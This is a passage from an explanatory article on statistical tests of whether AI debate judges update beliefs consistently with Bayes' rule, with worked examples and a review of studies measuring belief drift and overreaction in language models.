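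The experimenter can also take the weights from the judge. Paleka and colleagues include a check of this kind, which they call ExpEvidence, and Potash's test uses the same sum. In the warehouse case, the experimenter would withhold whether the owner raised the insurance cover and ask, in separate contexts, how probable arson is, how probable it is that the owner raised the cover, how probable arson is if the owner did, and how probable it is if the owner did not. If the answers are 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, the weighted average of the last two is 0.45, which is inconsistent with the first answer by 0.05. This works even for a single real case, because the judge's own uncertainty supplies the weights and the share of true claims no longer matters. It is also cheap, since Potash put about 1,600 questions to each model and paid at most about $70 per model.

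But one of the two values is false, so the judge has to reason from a supposition, which may not affect it as evidence would. The basic version also leaves out the debater. Potash's questions ask the model to suppose that it learns the extra fact "from a completely reliable check", and under that rule a naive judge's updating is correct. To include selection, the experimenter could ask the judge how likely an advocate is to produce a favourable fact, and what the judge would believe if the advocate did or did not. In the three-fact example, suppose the judge puts the chance of a favourable fact at 5/6, and says its belief would be 2/3 if the advocate produced one and 1/3 otherwise. These answers imply an average posterior of 0.61, although the judge began at 0.50. A judge that puts the chance at 1/2 and gives the same two beliefs is consistent, but wrong about how often the advocate produces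 a favourable fact. To catch that error, the experimenter has to compare the judge's expectations with what the advocate does.

### Three statistics

The average shift is the most direct measure of what a debater gains because it keeps its sign: it is positive if the judge moves towards the claim and negative if the judge moves away. The average must be taken over probabilities, because Bayes' rule does not conserve the average of the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The warehouse judge's posteriors of 0.60 and 0.20 average 0.40, as they should, but the average of their log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.38. Potash reports inconsistencies in log-odds, but averages the probabilities before converting the result. Log-odds are good for spotting errors near certainty, since a move from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as one from 33 to 50.

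*Martingale Score* uses a different statistic, which shares the paper's name. It comes from fitting a straight line through all the cases:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Δb is again the change in belief, and ε is the error term. The score is the slope, β₁, which must be zero if the martingale property holds. If a judge's beliefs move on average from 0.70 to 0.72 and from 0.30 to 0.28, its score is 0.04/0.40, or +0.10, and its beliefs are becoming more entrenched. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

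A shift that is the same in every case changes the intercept β₀ but leaves the slope the same, so a judge whose probability always rises by 0.10 gets a perfect Martingale Score. This seriously limits the score as a test of judges who are shown selected facts. With a lone advocate who reveals one fact out of three, the naive judge's probability rises by about 0.10 from a prior of 0.30 and by about 0.09 from a prior of 0.70. The slope is only about −0.02, even though the advocate gains a good deal in both cases.

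Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how far a belief moves with how much more certain it becomes. They define movement as the square of the change in belief, and uncertainty as b(1 − b) for a belief b, which is greatest at 1/2 and zero at 0 or 1. For a judge that updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the warehouse case, the judge goes from 0.40 to either 0.60 or 0.20, so its movement is 0.2² = 0.04 either way. Its uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and ends at 0.24 or 0.16, which average 0.20, so the expected reduction is also 0.04.

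The equality holds over any number of steps, so it is useful when a judge states a probability after every turn of a debate. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses to see whether both are heads. The person starts at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief moves to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

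Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is called excess movement. For a single step from b to b′ it simplifies to

(2b − 1)(b − b′)

which must average zero because b − b′ does. It is positive when the judge moves towards 1/2 and negative when it moves away. The first factor is zero when b is 1/2, so the test can't detect any error that starts from an even prior. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a set of moves from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass, although it plainly violates the martingale property. A judge with two answers to choose between will often start at 1/2, and its first step then contributes nothing to the test. For the remaining steps, they suggest collecting data until the total movement reaches at least 3 before relying on ordinary significance tests. At 0.04 a case, that would take 75 warehouse fires.

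### Noise in the judge's answers

Language models and people give somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice. *Martingale Score* uses a second model to estimate the first model's beliefs from its written reasoning, which adds more error. The second model's estimates correlate with those of other models and of two human raters at between 0.72 and 0.88.

Noise of this kind biases the slope downwards. Suppose the judge's true belief is 0.50, but by chance it states a prior of 0.60. Its posterior comes from a separate answer with a separate error, so it will probably be nearer 0.50, and the belief will seem to have fallen. A prior that is too low by chance will seem to rise. High stated priors therefore tend to come before falls and low ones before rises, even if the judge updates perfectly. For such a judge, with a large number of cases, the slope is

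− noise variance / (variance of true priors + noise variance)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.2, this is −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2. Nearly all the scores in *Martingale Score* are smaller than that in absolute value. Most are positive, so this noise would have hidden some entrenchment and cannot have created it.

Excess movement has a similar problem. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise adds twice its variance at each step. In this example that adds 0.02, which is half of the warehouse judge's genuine movement. Noise affects the average shift less, because upward and downward errors cancel and only the standard error grows. The exception is near the ends of the scale, where a judge whose belief is 0.02 can err upwards by much more than downwards.

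Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct the slope with a method that statisticians call an instrumental variable. They studied language models that choose chemistry and biology experiments over several rounds, so they had a series of beliefs for each model. The ordinary slope is the covariance of Δb with the current belief, divided by the variance of the current belief, where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The trouble is that the same error appears in both the current belief and the change that follows it. Akke and colleagues replace the current belief with the one before it:

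corrected slope = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The previous belief predicts the true current belief well, but its error comes from a different answer and is unrelated to the errors in Δbₜ, so the bias disappears. They tested the correction on a simulated agent that updates perfectly and reports its beliefs with noise. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction, and the corrected slope was +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. They use a related correction for excess movement, estimating the noise from successive changes in belief and subtracting it.

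The corrected slope needs three successive beliefs. A debate study might have only a prior and a posterior, but it can get the same benefit by eliciting the prior twice in separate contexts. One answer is used to calculate Δb and the other replaces bₜ₋₁. Averaging several answers for the prior also helps, but less completely. With four, the spurious slope of −0.2 shrinks to about −0.06. Both methods assume that the errors in different answers are unrelated. If a judge misreads the description of a case in the same way each time, neither method will remove the error.

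Some inconsistency will remain after any correction, and the experimenter has to decide how much to tolerate. Paleka and colleagues measure it by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. They count a check as failed if the inconsistency is at least as bad as giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning the presidency. Potash instead asks some questions in three wordings and estimates the noise from the variation between them. He subtracts a third of the noise variance from the square of the three-wording average, which leaves an estimate of the inconsistency that persists however he phrases the question. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large fluctuations may be real changes in a person's beliefs, in which case they count against the person and the experimenter should not remove them.

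### Errors that cancel

The table compares the three statistics for four imaginary judges. Half of the claims have a true prior of 0.30 and half 0.70, and they turn out true at those rates. The noisy judge's answers have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The drifting judge moves on average 0.02 further from 1/2, and the naive judge sees one fact that a lone advocate has chosen from three.

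| Judge | Average shift | Martingale Score | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly, exact answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Updates correctly, noisy answers | 0 | −0.20 | +0.020 |
| Drifts away from 1/2 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.008 |
| Naive, facing a lone advocate | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.002 |

The drifting judge has an average shift of zero because its rises from 0.70 offset its falls from 0.30. The naive judge's excess movement is close to zero because its upward shift moves it towards 1/2 when it starts at 0.30 and away from 1/2 when it starts at 0.70, and the two contributions nearly cancel.

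A pooled average can hide errors that cancel out. An advocate for the claim moves the naive judge from 0.50 to an average of 0.61, and an advocate against it moves the judge to an average of 0.39. An experimenter who pooled results from the two selection rules would find no average shift and might conclude that selection has no effect. Augenblick and Rabin found similar cancellation in real data. Beliefs moved too much early on and too little later, so total movement nearly matched total uncertainty reduction.

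Potash addresses this by measuring the size of the errors as well as their average. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. If a judge is 0.10 too high in half of the cases and 0.10 too low in the rest, its average error is zero, but its root mean squared error is 0.10. The distinction mattered in his results because, for six of the seven models, most of the persistent inconsistency varied from item to item and had no common direction.

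Squared errors make sense only if the experimenter knows what the judge should have said in each case. The experimenter knows this for invented cases, where the correct posterior is available, and when the weights come from the judge's own answers. Squared errors do not work for a matched collection of real cases, since even a perfect judge shifts by 0.06 on a pool with two favourable facts out of three. For real cases, the experimenter can only compare averages over groups, such as cases with high and low priors or cases from different subjects, and has to match the share of true claims to the prior within every group. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because with twenty groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a faultless judge would be expected to fail in one of them.

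## What does a failed or a passed test show about the judge?

A judge can fail the test because it updates incorrectly or because it has a false belief about where its evidence comes from. The naive judge in the three-fact example updates by Bayes' rule, but its average shift is +0.11 because it is wrong about how the facts were chosen. An experimenter who finds that an advocate's facts move a judge by +0.11 on average, even after matching the cases and allowing for noise, therefore can't tell from that shift alone why the judge failed.

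### A judge whose probability only rises

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives an example in which a false belief about the evidence can make perfect Bayesians look like Spee's judges. A large group of people all give a claim a probability of 0.50. After each receives some news, a quarter of them move to 0.80 and the rest become certain that the claim is true. The average is now 0.95, and nobody's probability has fallen.

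If they had thought that these two pieces of news were the only possible ones, their opinions would be incoherent, since no weighted average of 0.80 and 1 is 0.50. But they may have expected a third piece of news that never came. Molavi gives a set of beliefs that fits:

| | News that leads to 0.80 | News that leads to 1 | News that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claim false | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

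By Bayes' rule, the news in the first column gives a posterior of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.80, and the news in the second gives 1. The missing news would have shown that the claim was false. The average posterior they expected was therefore 0.3125 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.50, equal to their prior. They badly mispredicted the news they would hear but updated on it correctly.

Molavi proves that an explanation of this sort is almost always available to someone who sees only the prior and the posteriors. The condition is that, for some constant c, the average posterior for every event is at most c times its prior. For a claim that is either true or false, this rules out only a judge that starts at 0 or 1 and then moves. Suppose the posteriors average m, which is above the prior p. The judge may have expected to see these outcomes, in the same proportions, with probability p/m, and otherwise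 to see something that would refute the claim and take its posterior to 0. Its expected posterior is then (p/m) × m = p. If m is below p, the outcome it expected but never saw would have proved the claim instead.

Spee's judges could have used this defence. A court that starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.40 for a virtuous life or 0.50 for an immoral one might say that it had thought an ordinary life as likely as either of the others, and that an ordinary life would have cleared Gaia completely. The three posteriors would average (0.40 + 0.50 + 0)/3 = 0.30. Bringing the court a woman who has led an ordinary life would test this claim. Spee couldn't arrange that, but an experimenter with an AI judge can write the case in a few minutes.

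### What the experimenter knows about the evidence

The defence works only while the judge's expectations are unknown. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, argue that every laboratory study of updating tests both the theory of updating and the subjects' guesses about the experiment. They add that if those guesses are unrestricted, any behaviour can fit the theory, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. They propose limiting what subjects can reasonably guess, for example by producing the information during the experiment.

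Suppose the judge and the experimenter agree on which outcomes are possible, but not on how likely they are. The judge's prior must then lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless all the posteriors equal the prior. Molavi's group and Spee's court both fail this range condition. The naive judge passes, because its prior of 1/2 lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

The condition also appears in philosophy, where van Fraassen and Halpern derive it from the idea that a person's probabilities should always be able to match the proportions in some population. They note that it permits updating by Bayes' rule but doesn't require it. *Superconditioning* (2024) connects the condition with the reflection principle by proving that a prior and a set of posteriors can come from Bayesian updating exactly when they satisfy a general form of that principle.

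When there are only two possible outcomes, the experimenter can use the range condition to calculate what the judge must have expected. If a Bayesian judge would move to either a higher or a lower posterior, its probability of reaching the higher one must have been

(prior − lower posterior) / (higher posterior − lower posterior)

For the naive judge, this is (1/2 − 1/3)/(2/3 − 1/3) = 1/2. For the selection-aware judge, whose posteriors are 26/45 and 1/9, it is 5/6, which is how often the advocate actually shows a favourable fact. With three or more outcomes, many sets of expectations fit the same posteriors, so the experimenter has to ask the judge what it expects. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when an updating rule and a forecast of one's own later beliefs could come from a single mistaken model. A judge that forecasts an average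 posterior different from its prior is incoherent before it sees any facts. If the forecast averages to the prior but is wrong about how often each posterior occurs, the judge may simply misunderstand the debater.

Full conservation of expected evidence is the strictest of these tests. Molavi shows that it characterises judges who update by Bayes' rule and have correct beliefs about how often each outcome occurs. The table compares the three tests on Spee's court and the naive judge.

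| What the experimenter can assume about the judge's expectations | What must then hold | Spee's court | Naive judge facing a lone advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge does not move from 0 or 1 | Passes | Passes |
| The judge knows which outcomes are possible | The prior lies between the lowest and highest posteriors | Fails | Passes |
| The judge also knows how often each occurs | The average posterior equals the prior | Fails | Fails |

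These tests assume that the judge sees only what the experimenter shows it. Molavi points out that if the judge might have private information, the experimenter can again reject only a judge whose probability moves away from 0 or 1. A language model has such information if it recognises a real case from one of the facts, which is another reason to invent the cases.

### Telling the judge who chose the facts

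Telling the judge the selection rule removes the main reason it might be wrong about the debater. Comparing a judge who was told the rule with one who wasn't therefore helps to separate a false belief about the debater from faulty updating. Suppose a lone advocate shows one fact out of three, and the judge knows in both conditions that there are three.

| Average shift when untold | Average shift when told | Likely explanation |
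|---|---|---|
| +0.11 | 0 | The judge took the advocate's fact for a random one, and corrects this once it knows |
| +0.11 | +0.11 | The judge does not use what it was told |
| +0.11 | Between 0 and +0.11 | The judge allows too little for selection, or doubts what it was told |
| +0.11 | Below 0 | The judge discounts the fact too heavily |
| 0 | 0 | The judge already assumed that an advocate chose the fact |

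Randomly drawn facts help to check these explanations. A judge that isn't told how the facts were selected, but already assumes an advocate chose them, will shift downwards on average when the facts are random. If a judge knows the facts are random and its average shift is still not zero, it has some fault unrelated to selection.

A judge that shows the same shift in both conditions may understand that an advocate chose the fact but be unable to work out what that implies. The experimenter can test this by also telling the judge how often this advocate finds a favourable fact when the claim is true and when it is false. If the shift then disappears, the judge can apply Bayes' rule but couldn't derive the probabilities it needed from the selection rule.

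Partial adjustment is harder to interpret, because the judge may have good reason to doubt the experimenter. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a person who hears that evidence arises in one way but suspects that it arises in another. If τ is the person's trust in the description, they update by Bayes' rule as if the probability of a signal s in state ω were

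τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω)

where σ is the process described and ρ is the one they suspect. Suppose the judge is told that an advocate chose the fact, but gives a probability of 1/2 to a random draw. Its average shift is +0.06 when the description is true. A judge that believes the description completely and adjusts only halfway could have the same average shift. Such doubts seem to be common: Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as if they weren't completely confident in the description of the evidence.

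Noor and Yang show how to tell doubt about a message from faulty updating. Suppose a relative would text to ask for money with probability 2/3 if they needed it and 1/3 if they didn't, while for an acquaintance the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is two to one in both cases, so someone who starts with a probability of 1/2 that the sender needs money, and trusts both messages, should reach 2/3 for each. If they allow a 1 per cent chance that the message is from a scammer, who always asks for money, they still reach 0.66 for the relative but only 0.502 for the acquaintance, because a genuine request from an acquaintance is so unlikely that a scam is the better explanation. Under the common non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang compare, the posterior depends only on the ratio, so the rarity of the request has no such effect.

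An experimenter could use invented cases to check whether a judge doubts the description it is given of how an advocate selects facts. In one version, the judge reads that the advocate produces a certain kind of fact in 60 per cent of true cases and 30 per cent of false ones. In the other, the figures are 0.6 and 0.3 per cent, so the ratio is still two to one. If the judge's probability changes less in the second version, the judge probably doubts the description. If it gives the same wrong posterior in both, doubt is an unlikely explanation.

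The untold condition has its own complication, because a judge that doesn't know how to read a fact may respond to the uncertainty itself. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2019) gives an example with an urn of ten balls. A coin toss decides whether nine are red and one is black or the reverse. Someone copies the urn, adds either no balls or 45 of each colour to the copy, and draws a ball from it. A red draw raises the probability that a ball from the original urn is red to 0.82 if nothing was added, but only to 0.53 if the copy was diluted. A black draw lowers it to 0.18 or 0.47.

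A very cautious person considering a bet on red might assume the worst each time, and value the bet as if the probability were 0.53 after a red ball and 0.18 after a black one. These average 0.36, below the starting 0.50. The same person would also undervalue a bet on black. No mistaken belief about the copy could explain both, since a Bayesian who lowers the probability of red must raise the probability of black. An experimenter should therefore ask about the claim and its opposite in separate contexts, and see whether both averages fall.

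In their laboratory experiment, Epstein and Halevy found that people departed further from Bayes' rule when signals were hard to interpret than when they knew the signals' accuracy. Some of a told judge's improvement may therefore come from removing uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, even if the judge held no definite false belief about the debater.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

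A judge that ignores all evidence passes on all three statistics described earlier, because its average shift, Martingale Score and excess movement are all zero. Many other bad judges pass too. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) discusses a form of underreaction in which the posterior is an average of the prior and the correct Bayesian posterior. If a judge always moves half the correct distance, its rises and falls shrink in the same proportion and still cancel. They also cancel if it always moves twice the correct distance, or the correct distance in the wrong direction.

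Here are five judges in the warehouse case, where half of the owners raised their insurance cover. All five start at 0.40. Squared error is the same score as before, so lower is better. Responsiveness is the judge's change in belief divided by the correct change.

| Judge | Posterior if cover was raised | Posterior if not | Average posterior | Squared error | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
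| Updates correctly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Goes half as far | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Never moves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Goes twice as far | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Reads the evidence backwards | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −1 |

All five judges conserve expected evidence perfectly. The squared error identifies the judge that updates in the wrong direction, but it is the same for the judge that never moves and the one that moves twice as far as it should. Responsiveness distinguishes those two, so an experimenter needs both measures alongside the average shift. With many invented cases, responsiveness is the slope of a line fitted to a plot of the judge's changes against the correct ones. For real cases, where nobody knows the correct change, the experimenter can compare the judge's average posteriors for true and false claims. These are 0.50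 and 0.33 for the judge that updates correctly, and both are 0.40 for the judge that never moves.

In the told condition, a judge who learns that an advocate chose the facts might ignore them. The average shift would then fall from +0.11 to zero, as it would if the judge had learned to allow for selection. In the three-fact example, a judge who ignores the facts has a squared error of 0.25, against 0.22 for the selection-aware judge. With ten facts in the pool, the two are almost impossible to tell apart, because the advocate can nearly always find a favourable fact, so seeing one barely moves the selection-aware judge. A study meant to distinguish them should use small pools.

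A failed test also doesn't mean that a judge is less accurate than one that passes. With three facts in the pool, the naive judge fails but is still slightly more accurate than the dismissive judge, which passes. A judge that misunderstands its evidence may even do better by departing from Bayes' rule, as *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows for some learning problems. For example, when an advocate chooses from ten facts, the naive judge's squared error is about 0.27. A judge that updates only half as much has an error of about 0.26, because its underreaction partly makes up for its failure to allow for selection.

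### Further checks on a judge that passes

Testers can learn more from a pass by varying how the judge receives the same facts. A judge that updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same posterior whether it reads several facts together or one at a time. In *Divisible Updating*, Cripps calls updating rules with this property divisible. Some divisible rules overreact or underreact, but Cripps proves that, under certain further conditions, a divisible rule that also conserves expected evidence must be Bayesian.

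Suppose a judge starts at 0.50 and sees four favourable facts, drawn at random, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The correct posterior is 0.94. A judge that always moves half the correct distance reaches 0.72 if it reads the facts together, but 0.79 if it updates after each one. Comparing the two results therefore reveals a fault that the average shift does not. The judge that never moves still passes, since it ends at 0.50 either way. The facts should be drawn at random in this check because an advocate's decision to show another fact, or to stop, is also evidence.

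Two other checks are standard when a judge hears from several sources: its average belief should be the same whichever sources it hears, and its beliefs should become more spread out as it hears more sources, since better information takes a judge closer to 0 or 1. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) proves that with two sources, any beliefs that pass both checks could belong to a Bayesian, but with three or more, some beliefs that pass both could not, whatever the sources' reports might mean.

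Their counterexample works for a true-or-false claim with a prior of 1/2. In a version of the warehouse case, the judge always hears a neighbour, and may also hear a firefighter, an accountant or both. After hearing only the neighbour, the judge sometimes gives arson a probability of 1/6. The experimenter knows how often the judge holds each belief in each condition, but hasn't linked its answers across conditions.

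If the judge is Bayesian, its beliefs after the neighbour and the firefighter imply that hearing the firefighter never changes a belief of 1/6. They also imply that the judge is certain of arson after all three witnesses only if it was already certain before hearing the accountant. So a judge at 1/6 after the neighbour can never become certain. But the beliefs after the neighbour and the accountant imply that the accountant sometimes raises the judge from 1/6 to 2/3. The firefighter must then sometimes make it certain, because its beliefs after all three witnesses must average 2/3, and all of its possible beliefs at that point except certainty are below 2/3. A judge at 1/6 after the neighbour must therefore sometimes become certain, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

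An experimenter who looks only at the average and spread of beliefs in each condition can't see the contradiction. Linking the judge's answers case by case allows a more direct test. In the cases from a matched collection where the judge said 1/6 after hearing the neighbour, its answers should still average 1/6 after it hears the firefighter, the accountant or both.

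## What have tests of belief updating found in language models?

Language models fail parts of the test, but not always in the same direction. When they reason about a question without learning anything new, their opinions tend to drift further the way they already lean. When they receive a series of experimental results, they tend to react too strongly. The available studies vary the model's own reasoning, the results of experiments it has asked for, or the passages it reads, but none lets an advocate pick true facts from a known pool.

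### Reasoning without new evidence

In *Martingale Score*, Zhonghao He and colleagues measured how a model's opinions change while it reasons. They gave three kinds of question to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Forecasting questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. Questions of value came from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third kind, the model acted as an area chair at a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews. The model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o then read the steps and wrote down a probability after each one.

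The score is the slope described earlier, which is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. He and colleagues ran each of the six models with three prompts, so each average in the table covers 18 scores.

| Questions | Mean score, chain of thought | Significant scores | Mean score, debate with a copy | Significant scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
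| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 17 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

A score of 0.103 means that the expected change at each step is about 0.08 higher for a belief of 0.90 than for a belief of 0.10. With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores came from paper reviews under a prompt that told the model to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief". That prompt should have raised the score, and in forecasting it did. The average forecasting score was 0.062 under that prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with a prompt to think critically.

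GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the scores come from a reader following another model's reasoning. That makes the experiment a little more like a judge listening to a lone advocate. But GPT-4o received all the steps at once and gave all the probabilities in one answer, so it could see the later steps when it rated the first ones.

Suppose such a reader always starts at 0.50 and moves in four equal steps to 0.90 on half of the questions and to 0.10 on the other half. Its score is 0.43, far above any in the table, although it starts out favoring neither answer. If a Bayesian reader could tell from the first step where the argument would end, it would move all the way at once. A positive score therefore shows that the reader's opinion moves predictably, which violates conservation, but the cause may be slow updating rather than attachment to an initial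 view.

*Martingale Score* concludes from an analysis pooling the three domains that debate reduces entrenchment, but the averages for paper review show the opposite. The forecasting debates are also weak evidence of a pass, because their scores are imprecise. DeepSeek V3's debate score of −0.093 was not significant, while DeepSeek R1's chain-of-thought score was significant at only 0.012. The slope also does not measure any shift that is the same in every case, so even a precisely estimated zero would not show whether one side of the debate gained from such a shift.

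In forecasting, He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measured by the squared error from earlier. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and a forecaster who always says 0.50 gets 0.25. Combinations of model and prompt whose Martingale Scores were further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of 0 went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 with one slightly worse, so even models that scored 0 on the Martingale test were little better than chance at forecasting. He and colleagues say that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, but a prompt that forbids counterarguments could plausibly worsen both scores independently. Their regressions control for the prompt, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. They did not establish a link between Martingale Scores and accuracy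 in paper review, perhaps because conference decisions are noisy.

These tests don't involve a selection rule. The model receives all its information before it starts to reason, and He and colleagues leave its response to outside evidence for later work.

### Reacting to new results

Akke and colleagues studied models that do receive new evidence. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 plan experiments on seven chemical and biological datasets. In one, the aim was to find the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results from a table of real measurements. GPT-5-mini then used the model's reasoning to estimate the probability the model assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being in the best combination. The options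 in one dataset were too intertwined for this, so the findings about beliefs come from the other six.

Conservation of expected evidence applies here in its simplest form. The model chooses which experiments to run but not their results, and nobody hides the disappointing ones, so a naive judge would update correctly on this evidence.

After the correction for noise, the models' excess movement was positive and the slope was negative in every round, both of which indicate overreaction. Their beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on later ones. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments that the models proposed, and reached the same conclusion.

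The three prompts differed in how much the models could use what they already knew. One gave the real names of the chemicals. Another replaced most of the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept descriptions of their properties. A third disguised the task completely, so that the model was choosing among cars, animals and trees. The models overreacted by similar amounts under all three prompts.

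The probabilities that GPT-5-mini wrote down were badly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from GPT-5-mini and how much from the models it was reading. A reader that exaggerates can make a model appear to overreact. Suppose a model's belief in a solvent is 0.60 and the reader records 0.90. The next results are equally likely to move the belief to 0.50 or 0.70, which the reader records as 0.50 and 0.95. The model's belief conserves expected evidence exactly, but the average recorded belief falls from 0.90 to about 0.73. The noise correction does not remove this kind of consistent error. Beliefs inferred from the proposed experiments may be exaggerated in the same way, since a sensible batch of experiments concentrates on the options that look best.

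The averages can also hide a model's stubbornness about particular options. In the reaction dataset, when GPT-5.4 saw the real names, it picked X-Phos, a widely cited ligand, in 63 per cent of its selections and the best ligand in only 6 per cent. When the names were disguised, it picked X-Phos in 12 per cent and the best ligand in 49 per cent. Akke and colleagues say their results rule out entrenchment in the settings they studied, but a model may overreact to most results and still keep choosing a well-known chemical.

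### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Ordinary measurement noise can't explain the disagreement, since it lowers the slope and most of the scores in *Martingale Score* are positive. A reader that changes its beliefs gradually, or that knows how the argument ends, would raise the slope. This could explain some of the entrenchment, but nobody has tested it.

The two studies had no models in common, which might explain why their results differ. All the models whose beliefs Akke and colleagues measured were reasoning at length. Of the six older models, only DeepSeek R1 was trained to do so, and it scored significantly lower than the other five. But its chain-of-thought scores were still positive in all nine settings, so longer reasoning seems to weaken the drift without reversing it.

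The difference in task is the most likely explanation, and Akke and colleagues favour it. The older models worked from a fixed body of information, while the newer ones received data in every round. The disguised prompts support this reading. If entrenchment came from strong background knowledge, overreaction should have been weaker when the prompts used real chemical names, but it was not. Settling the matter would require running the same models on the same questions, with and without new facts between one stated belief and the next.

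If the task is responsible, both faults could occur in one judge. A debate judge might move too far when it reads a new fact, then drift further in the same direction while it reasons about that fact, and the two errors would add up. A study could check this by asking the judge for a probability right after it reads the fact and again after it reasons.

Akke and colleagues also found that the models kept proposing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even when their stated aim was to explore. When the researchers removed the list and let the models learn from past results only through a statistical tool, the models explored more widely. A model acting as a judge may likewise rely heavily on the facts it is shown and take little account of what a debater left out, but this is only a guess, because choosing experiments is a different task from judging claims.

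### Agreement with Bayes' rule

A model's beliefs can drift or jump for many reasons, and neither study knew what the model should have believed. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, took the standard from the model itself. For two candidate answers c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, Bayes' rule requires that

log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

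The left side is the update that the model's own expectations imply, and the right side is the update the model makes. Imran and colleagues read each probability directly from the model's predictions of the next words, using a separate run for each. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides across 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and preceding conversation.

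The coefficient was positive for every model tested and rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. But every model updated too little. For the smallest and largest models in each family, updates were on average 0.30 to 0.48 times as large as expected. For example, if evidence should multiply the odds on an answer by four, it should raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.80. At 0.48, the best figure, the model roughly doubles the odds and reaches only 0.66.

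A high coefficient does not rule out this fault, because a model that always made half the required update in log-odds would have a perfect correlation. Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The evidence consists of phrases to which the models assign much lower probability than the answers, and errors in estimating the expected update flatten the fitted line even if the model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues found flatter lines for less likely evidence. Their models were also small and had been trained only to predict text, so the results are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would treat a debater's facts.

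A simpler check is to give a model no evidence. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 0.60, writes an answer sampled from its own probabilities, and then answers the same question again. The first answer adds no information about the question, so the probability the model gives A the second time, averaged over the answers it might have written, should still be 0.60.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran this check on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They were following up Falck and colleagues (2024), who had found violations of the martingale property on artificial tasks, such as continuing a random sequence, and had concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the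 prompt included a few answers the model had given in separate runs. It shrank further after the researchers trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

The beliefs a model settled on could be less accurate than a single answer. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly answered questions from a test of common sense, without earlier answers in the prompt, the beliefs it settled on were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when it answered once in the usual way. With five earlier answers in the prompt, repeated answering also reached 78 per cent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift did not always mean better calibration either.

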